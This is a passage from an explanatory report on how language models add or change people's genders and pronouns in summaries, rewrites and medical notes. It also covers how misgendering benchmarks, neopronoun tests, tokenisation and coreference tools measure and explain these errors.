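Other errors came from assuming that every couple is a man and a woman. In one source, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o changed this to "her husband". When a writer announced a marriage to Kelsey and looked forward to calling her "my wife", Gemini added a joke that Kelsey would "make an honest man out of me". GPT-4o avoided this error when it rewrote a similar announcement about a woman called Joselyn, reporting that a local resident had announced "their engagement".

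The models also introduced gendered nouns, changing "salesperson" to "salesman" and "Regina's spouse" to "Regina's husband". The second case is less clear because the source calls the spouse "him", but someone who uses "he" might still prefer "spouse".

Gemini sometimes treated singular "they" as a plural. One writer complained that someone was "not the best journalist", and the rewrite was about several journalists. Another writer had met "Mr. Jackson next door" and added "They seem fine", and the rewrite referred to "the Jacksons".

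Sometimes a model replaced a gendered pronoun with "they". This happened for a florist and a hairdresser whom the sources called "he", and for a graphic designer, an occupation without a strong stereotype. The researchers found no case in which a model neutralised a pronoun that matched the stereotype, but with so few rewrites this could be chance. The rule counts all these rewrites as correct, so the low error rate for "he" and "she" does not show that the models always kept those pronouns.

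### Whether existing safeguards are too narrow

Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have already trained models to avoid gender bias, but that the training works mainly in situations that resemble common tests. Benchmarks such as WinoBias test whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations. GPT-4o and Gemini also made the fewest errors with occupations and explicit pronouns.

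The pattern is fairly well supported. Models from two companies behaved similarly with two different prompts, and people checked the automatic labels. The explanation is much less certain, because the researchers did not examine how either model was trained or compare it with a version without the safeguards.

There are simpler explanations. A model can copy "she" from a short text without any special training about gender. When the source has no pronoun to copy, the model is more likely to follow common patterns in its training data. Titles and kinship terms also convey gender more strongly than occupations do, so they could produce more gendered pronouns even if developers had applied the same safeguards to all three.

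The prompts may have led models to add gender more often than they would in everyday use. The journalistic prompt encouraged pronouns and descriptions of people, and the humorous prompt encouraged embellishments such as "the nice lady". A request to shorten an email might produce fewer additions. However, the main ProText rates count only pronouns, so a rewrite that added "lady" but no pronoun would not raise them.

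### Checking without a gender profile

The ProText rule could also serve as a form of output validation. For each summary or rewrite, the software would take these steps:

1. List the people in the source, including its writer, and the gendered words that refer to each of them.
2. Make the same list for the output and match the people in the two lists.
3. Flag anyone who has a gendered word in the output but none in the source, or whose gendered words have changed to a different gender.
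4. Replace an added word with a name, a neutral noun or "they", and restore any pronoun that the source used.

This doesn't require collecting sensitive personal data, and it works for strangers. The difficult part is matching words to people. The source about the social worker already contains "her", which refers to the grandmother, so a checker that only compared the pronouns in the two texts would find nothing new in Gemini's version.

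Applied strictly, the rule would give these results for some of the published examples:

| Source | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Social worker, no pronoun | "her" | Error |
| Hunter writing as "I" | "himself" | Error, if the check includes the writer |
| "salesperson" | "salesman" | Not covered, because the wording mentions only added pronouns |
| Florist, "his" | "they" | Allowed |
| One journalist, "they" | Several journalists | Allowed |

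The researchers treat "salesman" as an error, so a developer would want to extend the rule to added nouns. A check for changes from singular to plural would also be useful. Accepting "they" for the florist is a policy choice that may be wrong for some people, particularly transgender people who use gendered pronouns.

The comparison also depends on an accurate source. If a colleague wrongly calls Robin "he" during the meeting and the checker has only the transcript, it will accept "he" in the summary. The checker will also flag a correct "she" for Carla if nobody uses a pronoun for her during the meeting, and an automatic editor might then change it to "they". Giving the checker the attendance list would prevent both mistakes, but the list would then serve as a small set of gender profiles.

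The grader in the ProText study was not accurate enough to be used alone. It detected "she" in 73% of the rewrites where people found it, and "he" in 71%. Its prompt also specified which pronoun the main character should have, which may have influenced its answers. A newer model would probably do better.

### Tests of newer systems

Nobody appears to have published ProText results for newer models, but other research shows that commercial products still add genders. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the small model that summarises messages and notifications on Apple devices. The nonprofit created more than 70,000 texts about two people with different occupations, each with a pronoun that could refer to either person. In 77% of cases, the summary tied the pronoun to one of them. Of those summaries, 67% followed gender stereotypes, compared with about 50% expected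 from random guessing. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the model tended to link "she" to a nurse and "he" to a surgeon.

These errors would be hard to catch by comparing the output with the source, because the pronoun was already in the source and the model only made it refer to a particular person. If the checker's coreference program makes the same stereotyped guess about the source, the checker will find no difference between the two texts. The program would need to report when a pronoun is ambiguous.

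Adding a gender is more serious in medical notes. *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* describes four small models that summarised short conversations between doctors and patients. When the patient's gender was unclear, the models mostly assumed the patient was male. The researchers tried a prompt that told the models to identify the gender from context and use appropriate pronouns, but saw no significant improvement. This is unsurprising because the prompt still asked for a gender when the conversation did not reveal one. The researchers did not report trying a neutral instruction.

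Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes, which write medical notes from consultations. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products, without patient records, and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. They found about 49 distinct cases of an invented name or sex, in 34 consultations, but did not count the two separately, so the study gives no rate for gender alone. One note described a patient who had given his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Another product's notes sometimes described a patient of unspecified sex as female from the first line, so the default is not always masculine.

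A clinic that links its scribe to patient records would probably see fewer of these errors. But incorrect pronouns also occur in real use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) lists them among clinicians' complaints, in a category of 61 comments that also includes misspelled names and inappropriate language.

Fox and colleagues used a method close to a working source comparison. One model searched the notes for possible errors, then two models from different companies tried to refute each one, with a third to settle disagreements. Invented content was relatively easy to confirm, because a model could look for it in the transcript. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications, but only 6.1% from the search for omissions. An added gender should be similarly easy to confirm when the transcript contains no gendered words for the patient.

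Two clinicians, one of them a study author, reviewed 33 of the confirmed errors and agreed with 32. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, so the panel's strict standard probably excluded many real errors.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the results. The researchers, whose company sells evaluation tools, gave the same model the same 1,295 candidates under two sets of instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to refute a candidate if at all possible, and 79.0% when asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected. A developer who uses a model to compare summaries with their sources therefore has to specify what counts as an error, including whether "he" is acceptable when the source says only "husband".

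## Repeating names instead of pronouns, and how checkers score it

Software that finds an added "her" in a summary can replace it with the person's name instead of singular "they". A proper-noun default is a rule that the model should repeat names and avoid pronouns. It can look safer than "they", but it makes some texts harder to read and makes it harder to measure whether a model treats people equally.

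In this invented summary, Sam has not stated any pronouns and the model has guessed:

> Sam presented his plan to the auditors. He said he would send them the figures himself once his manager had approved the budget.

With singular "they", it becomes:

> Sam presented their plan to the auditors. They said they would send them the figures themself once their manager had approved the budget.

With the name repeated, it becomes:

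> Sam presented Sam's plan to the auditors. Sam said Sam would send the auditors the figures personally once Sam's manager had approved the budget.

The first version contains a gender assumption. The second doesn't, but a reader has to work out whether Sam or the auditors will send the figures, and whose manager has to approve the budget. The third makes both points clear, but hardly anyone would write it. "Sam" appears five times in two sentences, and "Sam said Sam would" might make a reader wonder if there are two Sams. Names also have no reflexive form, so "himself" had to become "personally".

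A good writer following the same rule would restructure the sentences:

> Sam presented a plan to the auditors and promised to send them the figures after a manager had approved the budget.

This reads well and uses the name once, but the reader can no longer tell that the plan and the manager were Sam's. A model told only to use names could produce either of the last two versions, so a developer should also give it an example of the preferred style.

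### What the name rule leaves unsolved

With the name rule, the model doesn't have to choose between "their" and "theirs" or produce the correct forms of "xe", and readers can't mistake the reference for a group, as they can with "they".

Repeating names instead of pronouns does not remove gendered nouns. "Sam is the chairman of the budget group" follows the rule, and so would the change from "salesperson" to "salesman" that Kotek and colleagues found in a rewrite.

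Repeating names instead of pronouns can make matters worse when the name is a former one. Suppose the company directory still lists Robin under a former name. A summary that uses that name once and then "they" deadnames Robin once, but a summary that repeats the name might do so five times. A checker that looks only at pronouns would find no error in either summary. Senko and Voigt treat deadnaming and using the wrong pronouns as separate ways of misrepresenting someone. The software therefore still needs an accurate record of current names.

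A text may not name everyone it mentions. The model can repeat a role noun instead, such as "the engineer" for the supplier's engineer, but this becomes ambiguous if the text mentions a second engineer. Some role nouns are gendered in English, such as "waitress", and many more are in German. The writer of a first-person message may give neither a name nor a role, so the model has to use a description such as "a local resident".

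Repeating names also leaves out the person's pronouns. If a summary calls Robin "Robin" throughout and a second model turns the summary into an email, the second model has no "they" to copy. In the experiment by Kotek and colleagues, the models often added "he" or "she" in this situation. A company that uses the name rule would therefore need to give the attendance list to every model that handles the text.

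### How repeated names affect reading

Writers normally use a name to introduce someone or return to them after a while, and a pronoun when that person is already the focus. Readers slow down when a name appears where they expect a pronoun. Psychologists call this the repeated-name penalty, a term from *Pronouns, Names, and the Centering of Attention in Discourse* (Gordon, Grosz and Gilliom, 1993). In the paper's first experiment, young adults read passages that began with a sentence about a named person. The next three sentences used either the same name or a pronoun as the subject. People read the sentences with pronouns faster, but understood both versions about equally well.

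In *The repeated name penalty effect in children's natural reading*, Eilers, Tiffin-Richards and Schroeder (2018) tracked the eye movements of 25 adults and 23 children, mostly nine or ten years old, as they read 52 short stories in German. In one story, Peter gets out of bed, and then either "Peter" or "he" makes breakfast. Across both age groups, people on first reading spent an average of 527 milliseconds on the words after a repeated name and 484 milliseconds on the same words after a pronoun. For adults alone, the difference was only 20 to 27 milliseconds.

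Readers also looked back more often from a repeated name (11%) than from a pronoun (7%). But from the words that came next, they looked back more often after a pronoun (37%) than after a name (29%). Total reading time on those words, including rereading, did not differ significantly. A repeated name seems to cause a brief hesitation but no lasting difficulty, at least in a simple story.

Two main theories could explain why "Sam said Sam would" is so distracting. According to centering theory, which Gordon and colleagues were testing, each sentence has one central person or thing that links it to the sentence before, and readers expect a pronoun for it. A rival theory is that a name brings more information to mind than a pronoun does, so readers spend time looking for the reason the writer used it.

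The penalty depends on the sentence. Kennison and Gordon (1997), in *Comprehending Referential Expressions During Reading*, found it when the repeated name was the subject of two sentences in a row, but not when it was an object. *Additive Effects of Repetition and Predictability during Comprehension* describes studies of the N400, an electrical brain response that is typically larger when a word is harder to fit into its context. The second "Daniel" in "Daniel moved the cabinet because Daniel..." produced a larger N400 than when the sentence began with "Daniel and Amanda", where the mention of two people gives a good reason to repeat the name.

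The name rule should therefore work better for a meeting summary, where the subject keeps changing, than for a biography or reference letter about one person. Repeating a role causes a similar problem. According to *Semantic Relations Cause Interference in Spoken Language Comprehension*, people read repeated descriptions such as "the girl" more slowly when that person is already the focus.

These experiments do not show whether a name or singular "they" is the better fallback, because Eilers and colleagues compared names with gendered pronouns, which a model cannot use for Sam without guessing. Singular "they" can also cause delays and misunderstandings, so names would need to be compared with it directly.

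### Two ways to test a model's pronouns

The name rule also complicates testing, because most tests of misgendering look for pronouns. Subramonian and colleagues compared two common kinds of test for convergent validity, meaning whether they give the same results.

A probability-based test fills a blank in a text with each of a fixed set of pronouns and compares the model's perplexity on the results, without having the model write anything. In one example, the text introduces Reise, whose pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs, and continues "___ rarely showed any emotion". The model passes if the version with "Xe" has the lowest perplexity. If another version does, such as the one with "He", the test counts it as misgendering.

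A generation-based test has the model continue a text and then checks the continuation. One prompt introduces Jaime, an American actor, and uses "they" for Jaime. A small Llama model continued, "In 2017, she played the role of the main character", which misgenders Jaime.

The researchers made generation versions of two existing probability-based datasets, MISGENDERED and RUFF, and a probability version of an existing generation-based dataset, TANGO. To turn an item like Reise's into a generation test, they ended the text just before the blank and let the model continue from there. In a second version, they filled the blank with the correct pronoun and asked for a continuation after that sentence. For TANGO, they shortened the model's continuation so that it contained one pronoun, then replaced that pronoun with a blank.

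They ran both kinds of test on six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families. The tests covered "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

A probability-based test of this kind cannot detect a preference for names because it only scores pronouns. "Reise rarely showed any emotion" is a good sentence, but a model that would nearly always repeat Reise's name is still scored on pronouns it would hardly ever write.

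### TANGO and the first-pronoun rule

*I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) introduced the TANGO dataset. Its misgendering part has 2,880 prompts based on sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a collaborative website about transgender and nonbinary people. Each prompt introduces one person and uses one of six pronouns (he, she, they, xe, ey or fae). A quarter of the prompts use names associated with men, a quarter names associated with women, a quarter neutral names, and a quarter descriptions by role, such as "the cellist in my orchestra".

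To score a continuation, a program has to find the pronoun that refers to the person in the prompt. Ovalle and colleagues first tried two coreference tools, but these had trouble linking "they" and neopronouns to the right person, and the test was most concerned with people who use those pronouns. They replaced the tools with a simple rule that compares the first pronoun in the continuation with the pronoun in the prompt and counts the continuation as correct if both belong to the same pronoun set.

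The researchers checked the rule against human judgments of 1,200 continuations from three models. Three workers judged each continuation, and the rule matched the majority judgment on 85.1% of GPT-2's texts, 88.8% of GPT-Neo's and 94.5% of OPT's. The last figure is probably too high, because some of OPT's continuations just repeated the prompt. The human judgments were imperfect too. In a trial round, the workers mislabeled 45% of the examples with neopronouns, and after some training they still mislabeled 17%.

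The scores are now mostly of historical interest. Human raters found that GPT-2 used consistent pronouns 82% of the time for people who used "he" or "she", 46% for "they" and 10% for neopronouns. An early version of ChatGPT scored 96%, 95% and 74% on the automatic measure.

The three older models were better at keeping "they" for someone known only by their role, like the cellist, than for someone with a neutral name. The difference was tiny in one model, but in another the share of correct continuations rose from 22% for neutral names to 67% for roles. Human readers also accept "they" more easily for a stranger than for a named person. A developer who tested a neutral default only on people like the supplier's engineer could therefore overestimate how well it would work for Robin.

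Ovalle and colleagues warn that the rule cannot handle texts about several people. Their prompts mention only one person, but a model can introduce others in its continuation.

### How often the two kinds of test disagree

Across the datasets and models, Subramonian and colleagues found that the two kinds of test gave conflicting results for 20.2% of the items, with one test counting the model's behaviour as correct and the other as misgendering. For items with "xe", the figure was 24.2%.

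Two unrelated tests can agree on about 80% of items by chance. If each test marked 89% of items correct and the errors fell at random, the tests would disagree on about 20% of items (2 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.196).

The more detailed results for MISGENDERED suggest that something like this happened. For each combination of model and pronoun, the researchers calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient between the two tests, using the version in which the model continued from the blank. This coefficient is 1 when two tests always agree and about 0 when one test's results do not help to predict the other's. The 23 coefficients ranged from −0.045 to 0.177, and for 20 of them the 95% confidence interval clearly included zero. Whether a model passed the probability test for a particular item was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would use the right pronoun when it wrote freely.

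Random variation in the generated text accounts for some of this disagreement. A probability test gives the same result each time, but models sometimes used the right pronoun in one continuation of a prompt and the wrong one in another. The researchers generated five continuations for each prompt but used only the first to measure agreement, so the two methods could disagree even if they measured the same tendency. On MISGENDERED, the variation between continuations was highest on average for "xe", and it tended to fall when the prompt included one more correct use of the pronoun.

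Another reason is that probability tests use sentences that a model might never write and limit its choice to a few words. Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing a test that fits how people will use the model. A probability test makes sense for software that ranks ready-made replies, but a developer whose model writes meeting summaries should test the summaries.

### What people found in 2,400 continuations

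Generation-based tests have their own problems if a program does the scoring. Subramonian and colleagues used the first-pronoun rule for their comparison, then had people read 2,400 continuations to see what it missed. These invented continuations of the prompt about Jaime, who uses "they", show several of the problems they describe:

| Continuation | Result under the rule | What a careful reader would find |
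|---|---|---|
| They moved to Toronto, where critics loved her work. | Correct | Misgendering later in the text |
| Jaime's mother said she was proud. | Misgendering | No error, because "she" is the mother |
| Jaime's parents said they were proud of him. | Correct | Misgendering, because "they" is the parents |
| They became the festival's favourite actress. | Correct | A gendered noun that may be wrong |
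| Jaime won an award. Jaime lives in Toronto. | Correct | No pronoun for Jaime |

Later errors matter more as texts get longer. A summary can start with the right pronoun and switch to a wrong one by the third paragraph. GPT-4o made this kind of error within a few sentences when it rewrote the message about Mrs. Thompson. A rule that checks only the first pronoun misses these errors because it tests only the text closest to the prompt, where the correct pronoun is easiest to copy.

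Pronouns for other people can cause both false alarms and missed errors, as the mother and the parents in the table show. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in an average, so the overall score could be about right even if many individual results are wrong. Such a score may be acceptable for comparing models, but it is no use for deciding whether to edit a particular summary.

Checking every pronoun would catch errors that come after the first one, but a checker must resolve coreference to do this well. Newer models resolve coreference better than the tools Ovalle and colleagues rejected in 2023, so developers no longer have the same reason to check only the first pronoun.

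Pronoun rules cannot detect gendered nouns that a model adds. Some models called Elizabeth, whose pronouns were he/him, a "girl". If the next pronoun is "he", a pronoun rule still marks the text as correct. The prompt gave no basis for "girl", so a checker could flag the word as a gender assumption without deciding whether Elizabeth is a girl.

Some models also discussed pronouns in their continuations. If a continuation mentions that people used to call Jaime "he", a checker that looks only at the first pronoun would wrongly count the text as misgendering Jaime. GPT-4 made similar mistakes with quotations and past beliefs when Hossain and colleagues used it as a checker.

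### When avoiding a pronoun counts as correct

Models often repeated a person's name or occupation and used no pronoun for them. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, did this especially often for people who use "xe". The automatic scoring counted a continuation without any pronoun as correct.

This is reasonable if the only question is whether the text contains a wrong pronoun. It becomes misleading when a developer uses the score to compare how a model treats different people. Suppose a model writes 100 passages about someone who uses "he" and 100 about someone who uses "xe":

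| Passages | Person who uses "he" | Person who uses "xe" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pronoun | 86 | 6 |
| Wrong pronoun | 4 | 4 |
| No pronoun | 10 | 90 |
| Score if "no pronoun" counts as correct | 96% | 96% |
| Share correct when there is a pronoun | 96% | 60% |

The scores are identical, but the model almost never uses the second person's pronoun, and 40% of the pronouns it does use for that person are wrong. Training a model to raise this score could widen the difference, because avoiding "xe" is easier than learning to use it.

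Leaving out the passages without pronouns would show the 60% but hide how rarely the model used pronouns. A test should therefore report all three outcomes separately for each pronoun. The same applies to the ProText rule, which also accepts output without pronouns.

Human writers show a milder form of this pattern. *Does nonbinary they inherit the binary pronoun production system?* (Arnold, Marquez and colleagues, 2022) examined published articles by 27 writers, each of whom had written about at least one nonbinary person who uses "they" and at least one person who uses "he" or "she". The researchers classified 723 references as either pronouns or names and descriptions, leaving out possessives, reflexives and the first mention of each person.

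The researchers first looked at cases where the previous sentence mentioned the person and no one else the pronoun could refer to. Writers used a pronoun 53% of the time for people who go by "he" or "she", but only 37% of the time for people who go by "they". All of these writers were willing to use singular "they", so opposition to it does not explain the difference.

Avoiding ambiguity does not explain the difference either. Writers still used "they" 34% of the time when it could also have referred to someone else in the previous sentence, and the overall difference remained significant after Arnold and colleagues adjusted for possible ambiguity. The researchers suggest that "they" comes to mind less readily because this use is newer, or that writers worry readers will not understand it.

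The pattern may not hold in speech or among younger people. *Gender Competition in the Production of Nonbinary 'They'* (Arnold, Venkatesh and Vig, 2024) reports two experiments in which college students told stories about characters who used "they", "she" or "he". The students used "they" at least as often as the other pronouns.

Models may have learned to avoid some pronouns from articles like those in the 2022 study, but nobody has shown that this is why Llama repeated names for people who use "xe". Those people may notice the repetition whatever its cause. Senko and Voigt argue that using someone's stated name and pronouns affirms that person's identity. A summary that uses "she" for Carla but only repeats Robin's name contains no wrong words, but it gives that affirmation only to Carla.

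A rule that replaced everyone's pronouns with names would remove this inequality, but it would also remove Carla's "she" and make some sentences awkward. If the rule applies only to people whose pronouns are unknown, a developer can check it by counting how often the model uses a pronoun for each person on the attendance list. The rates for Robin and Carla should be similar when they have similar roles in the summary.

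## How models handle neopronouns

Suppose another colleague, Kai, uses xe/xem/xyr. Unlike Robin's "they" and Carla's "she", these pronouns rarely appear in a model's training data, and researchers have tested most checkers only on "he", "she" and "they". By 2025 the best models nearly always chose the right neopronoun when the prompt listed its forms, but they did noticeably worse when they had to infer it from the surrounding text.

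### Declared pronouns in 2023

Each item in *MISGENDERED*, a 2023 benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, states a person's pronouns and then gives a sentence with a gap. One item gives Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself and continues, "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?" The model only ranks the matching forms from 11 pronoun sets ("him", "her", "them", "xem" and so on) by probability.

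The researchers combined 50 sentences of this kind with 500 American first names and several ways of declaring the pronouns to make 3.8 million items. They tested 19 models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

On average, the models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for the eight neopronouns. Random guessing among the 11 pronoun sets would be right about 9% of the time, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns, presumably because they kept choosing more familiar words. Neopronoun scores ranged from 18.1% for "thon" to 1.0% for "vi".

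The models often relied on a person's name instead of the declared pronoun, even when that pronoun was a common one. When the declared pronoun was "he", the models used it 92.1% of the time for men's names but only 34.7% of the time for women's names.

Declaring all five pronoun forms instead of two raised the neopronoun score from 4.8% to 9.4%. Worked examples in the prompt helped far more. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B rose from 16.5% to 64.7%, even though the examples used different pronouns from the one in the test item. The two other models peaked at 45.4% and 38.8% with six examples, then got worse with more. The examples also lowered LLaMA-7B's score on "they", from 92.5% with no examples to 80.7% with 20.

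### The same test on newer models

Tang and colleagues ran an updated version on five models in July 2025. Each prompt gave the person's pronouns, and the model had to supply the missing word. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the pronouns in each group.

| Model | he, she | they | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
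| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87 | 94 | 74 | 94 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89 | 64 | 62 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 24 | 31 | 89 |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had no general difficulty with neopronouns here, and Claude did better on them than on "he" and "she". DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably have little to do with rare pronouns, since it scored only 21.0% on "he". Tang and colleagues suggest the cause was less English in its training data. But adding examples to the prompt raised its score on "he" to 77.9%, so the model may instead have misunderstood what kind of answer to give.

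As in 2023, the examples did not help everyone. Accuracy on "he" and "she" fell in four of the five models, including a drop from 89% to 78% in Qwen-Turbo. A developer who added such examples to every prompt to help Kai could cause the model to misgender Carla more often.

The task is also easier than most real ones. In the published example, the declaration lists all five forms, so the model only has to copy the right one. Kai's profile lists only three, so a model would have to derive the reflexive "xemself" from those. The weaker models had trouble even with copying. Across all pronouns, Qwen-Turbo got 91.2% of nominative forms right but only 34.2% of independent possessives, such as "hers" and "xyrs".

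Tang and colleagues added a reverse task, in which the model infers gender from a pronoun. The model reads "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must choose whether Alex is most likely male, female or nonbinary. GPT-4o gave the expected answer, "nonbinary", for 99.9% of the sentences with neopronouns. It is doubtful whether developers should want this, because pronouns do not establish anyone's gender identity. Names also affected some models' answers. When a sentence used "he" for someone with a woman's name, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7% of the time.

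### Neopronouns in running text

In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested 22 models without declaring any pronouns. They rewrote each of 200 prompts from TANGO with the same 11 pronoun sets. One prompt introduces a writer called Sophia and continues "vi gained some fame for vis debut novel, and". The model has to treat "vi" as Sophia's pronoun and continue the text.

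The score is the share of pronouns in the continuation that belong to the right set. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest average across the 11 sets (75%), followed by GPT-4o (73%) and GPT-4 (65%). GPT-2 averaged 22%. The order of difficulty was much the same in most models:

1. "He" and "she" were the easiest.
2. "They" came next.
3. "Xe", "ze" and "ey" were harder.
4. "Ae", "co", "e", "thon" and "vi" were the hardest.

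"Thon" had been the easiest neopronoun in the 2023 benchmark, so a pronoun's rank depends partly on the test.

According to an appendix, even the most advanced models rarely exceeded 50% on neopronouns such as "ae" and "thon". This is hard to reconcile with the averages. To average 75%, Claude 4 Sonnet would have needed about 66% on the eight neopronouns, even with perfect scores on "he", "she" and "they".

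Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 97% in the test by Tang and colleagues two months later. Much of the gap probably comes from the missing declaration, but the scoring differs too. Shan and colleagues count a continuation without pronouns as a failure. This partly explains Gemini 1.5 Pro's low score, since almost half of its continuations had none. Subramonian and colleagues' automatic scoring would have counted those as correct. The score also includes every pronoun in the continuation, so a correct "she" for Sophia's editor would lower it. Nobody has measured the declaration's effect by running the same sentences with and without it.

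When a model replaced a neopronoun, it usually wrote "he" or "she". "Xe" and "ze" tended to become "she", while "ae", "co" and "thon" often became "he". Some models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, used "they" moderately often, and Gemini 1.5 Flash used it most.

Claude 4 Sonnet also changed ordinary pronouns that did not match the name. One prompt used "his" for a writer called Sophia, and the model continued with "her". Shan and colleagues describe this as an attempt to keep the text coherent, but it misgenders a Sophia who uses "he". DeepSeek R1, which they left out of the main results, discussed the mismatch instead of continuing the text.

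The overall index is less useful than these details for choosing a model. It averages seven scores, including the tone of the output and accuracy on maths problems. The score for pronouns measures mainly how evenly a model performs:

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the mean of the 11 accuracies and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. A model with 95% accuracy on "he" and "she", 90% on "they" and 45% on each neopronoun would score about 0.7. A model with only 10% accuracy on every pronoun would score 1.

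Two other parts of the index use prompts that give no gender, such as "My friend is a doctor". These parts measure how close a model comes to using all the pronoun sets except "they" equally. A model that always wrote "they" as a neutral default would therefore not raise its score.

There seem to be no results on English neopronouns for models released in 2026. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives results by pronoun only for "he", "she" and "they", and it covers older open models such as Llama 3.1. Kotek and colleagues left neopronouns out of ProText because none of their writers used them and models already struggled with "they". Eight people who often use neopronouns read the texts for them and confirmed that neopronouns could be added by search-and-replace, so a test of current models would be fairly easy to build.

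### How tokenisation breaks up rare pronouns

The obvious reason for the poor results is that neopronouns are rare. In C4, a large collection of web text, Hossain and colleagues found masculine pronouns in about 220 times as many documents as forms of "xe". *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more specific account of how rarity leads to poor results.

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, or tokens. The model learns an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token. Byte-pair encoding, the most common method, starts with single characters. It repeatedly joins whichever two neighbouring pieces occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token, and rare words remain in several:

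| Form | he | she | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | he | she | xe |
| Accusative | him | her | x + em |
| Dependent possessive | his | her | x + ir |
| Independent possessive | his | hers | x + irs |
| Reflexive | him + self | her + self | x + ir + self |

Forms of "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens, while forms of the study's neopronouns average 1.87. Pieces such as "em" and "ir" (as in "xir", a variant of the possessive "xyr") also occur in many unrelated words, so their embeddings do little to help the model recognise a pronoun. Ovalle and colleagues argue that the model then fails to learn the pronoun's grammar and falls back on one whose grammar it has learned.

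Four small open models from the Pythia family often made grammatical mistakes with "xe". Given a choice between a correct sentence and versions with a stray word such as "the" or "those" before the pronoun, the models chose an ungrammatical version 85% to 95% of the time. They also chose the wrong form of "xe" in 76% to 80% of cases. Models that made more of these mistakes with a pronoun also tended to use it less consistently for the right person. This correlation does not show that bad grammar causes misgendering, since the pronoun's rarity could cause both.

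The proposed remedy, pronoun tokenisation parity, provides better evidence. The researchers added each form of "xe" to the vocabulary as a single token with a new embedding, so "xem" became one token, like "him". They then trained the models further on Wikipedia biographies, after replacing "he" or "she" with "xe" in some of them. They gave other models the same training with the original tokens, to separate the effect of the new tokens from that of seeing more examples.

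One version of the training adjusted the whole model. The other adjusted only the embeddings, on the theory that the model already handles English pronouns and only has to be trained to treat "xe" as one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by the smallest model when 10% of the biographies used "xe".

| Training | he | she | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Whole model, original tokens | 89.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 |
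| Whole model, new tokens | 94.8 | 83.5 | 37.8 |
| Embeddings only, original tokens | 86.5 | 72.9 | 16.8 |
| Embeddings only, new tokens | 85.0 | 72.2 | 53.6 |

The new tokens added 23 points when the researchers trained the whole model and 37 points when they trained only the embeddings. The paper's headline result, 58.4%, is higher, but it required half of the biographies to use "xe".

The remedy taught the model only some of the grammar. Errors with stray words fell from 85% to between 27% and 35%, but the model still chose the wrong form of "xe" about 60% of the time. The version with the best result for "xe" also lost almost 12 points on "he". The researchers consider this loss acceptable because that version helps the group the model served worst, but they leave the choice to the people affected.

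Tokenisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. "Xe" and several other nominatives are single tokens, yet in the 2023 benchmark the models did worst on the nominative forms of neopronouns (3.2%) and best on the reflexives (12.5%), which tokenisers split the most. A single-token pronoun can also be hard to learn if the same letters have other uses. *GRUFF* (2026) suggests this is why models handle the German neopronoun "en" much worse than "xier".

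Models can also overcome splitting. According to Ovalle and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude use byte-pair encoding too, and later models from both families scored 97% and 98% on declared neopronouns without special tokens. The remedy is also impractical for most developers because it requires access to the model's weights and new tokens for every pronoun set. The researchers tested it only with "xe" and on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

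### Extending the checkers

The people Hossain and colleagues surveyed wanted any checker to allow for neopronouns, but nobody appears to have tested a complete checker on text about people who use neopronouns. Researchers have tested some components, mainly coreference and the models' own use of the pronouns.

In principle, a word list is easy to extend to neopronouns. *MISGENDERMENDER* already drew its list from the 2023 benchmark's pronoun table, which includes them. To find a wrong "she" for Kai, the checker needs Kai's profile but no rules for how "xe" works. The profile should contain all five forms of the pronoun, because a list with only "xyr" would flag a correct "xir" for someone who uses that variant. Some neopronouns would probably cause new false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found "co" in web pages as the abbreviation for Colorado, and a checker that ignored capitals could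 flag the "CO" in a Denver address as misgendering Carla.

Coreference resolution, which links a pronoun to the person it refers to, is harder with neopronouns. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) reports that the systems of the time found at least 95% of references with "he" or "she", about 90% of those with "they" and 13% of those with neopronouns. Two of the systems found no references with neopronouns.

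Later systems had similar trouble. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) tested systems on 1,440 sentences such as "The counselor informed the patient that xyr qualifications were in psychology", where the system has to decide which of two people the pronoun refers to. Two specialised systems, LingMess and CAW-coref, scored well on "he" and "she", close to chance on "they" and far below chance on "xe". A system can score below chance by linking the pronoun to neither person. LingMess has the same lead author as fastcoref, the program the *MISGENDERMENDER* checker uses, so that checker may well have the same weakness.

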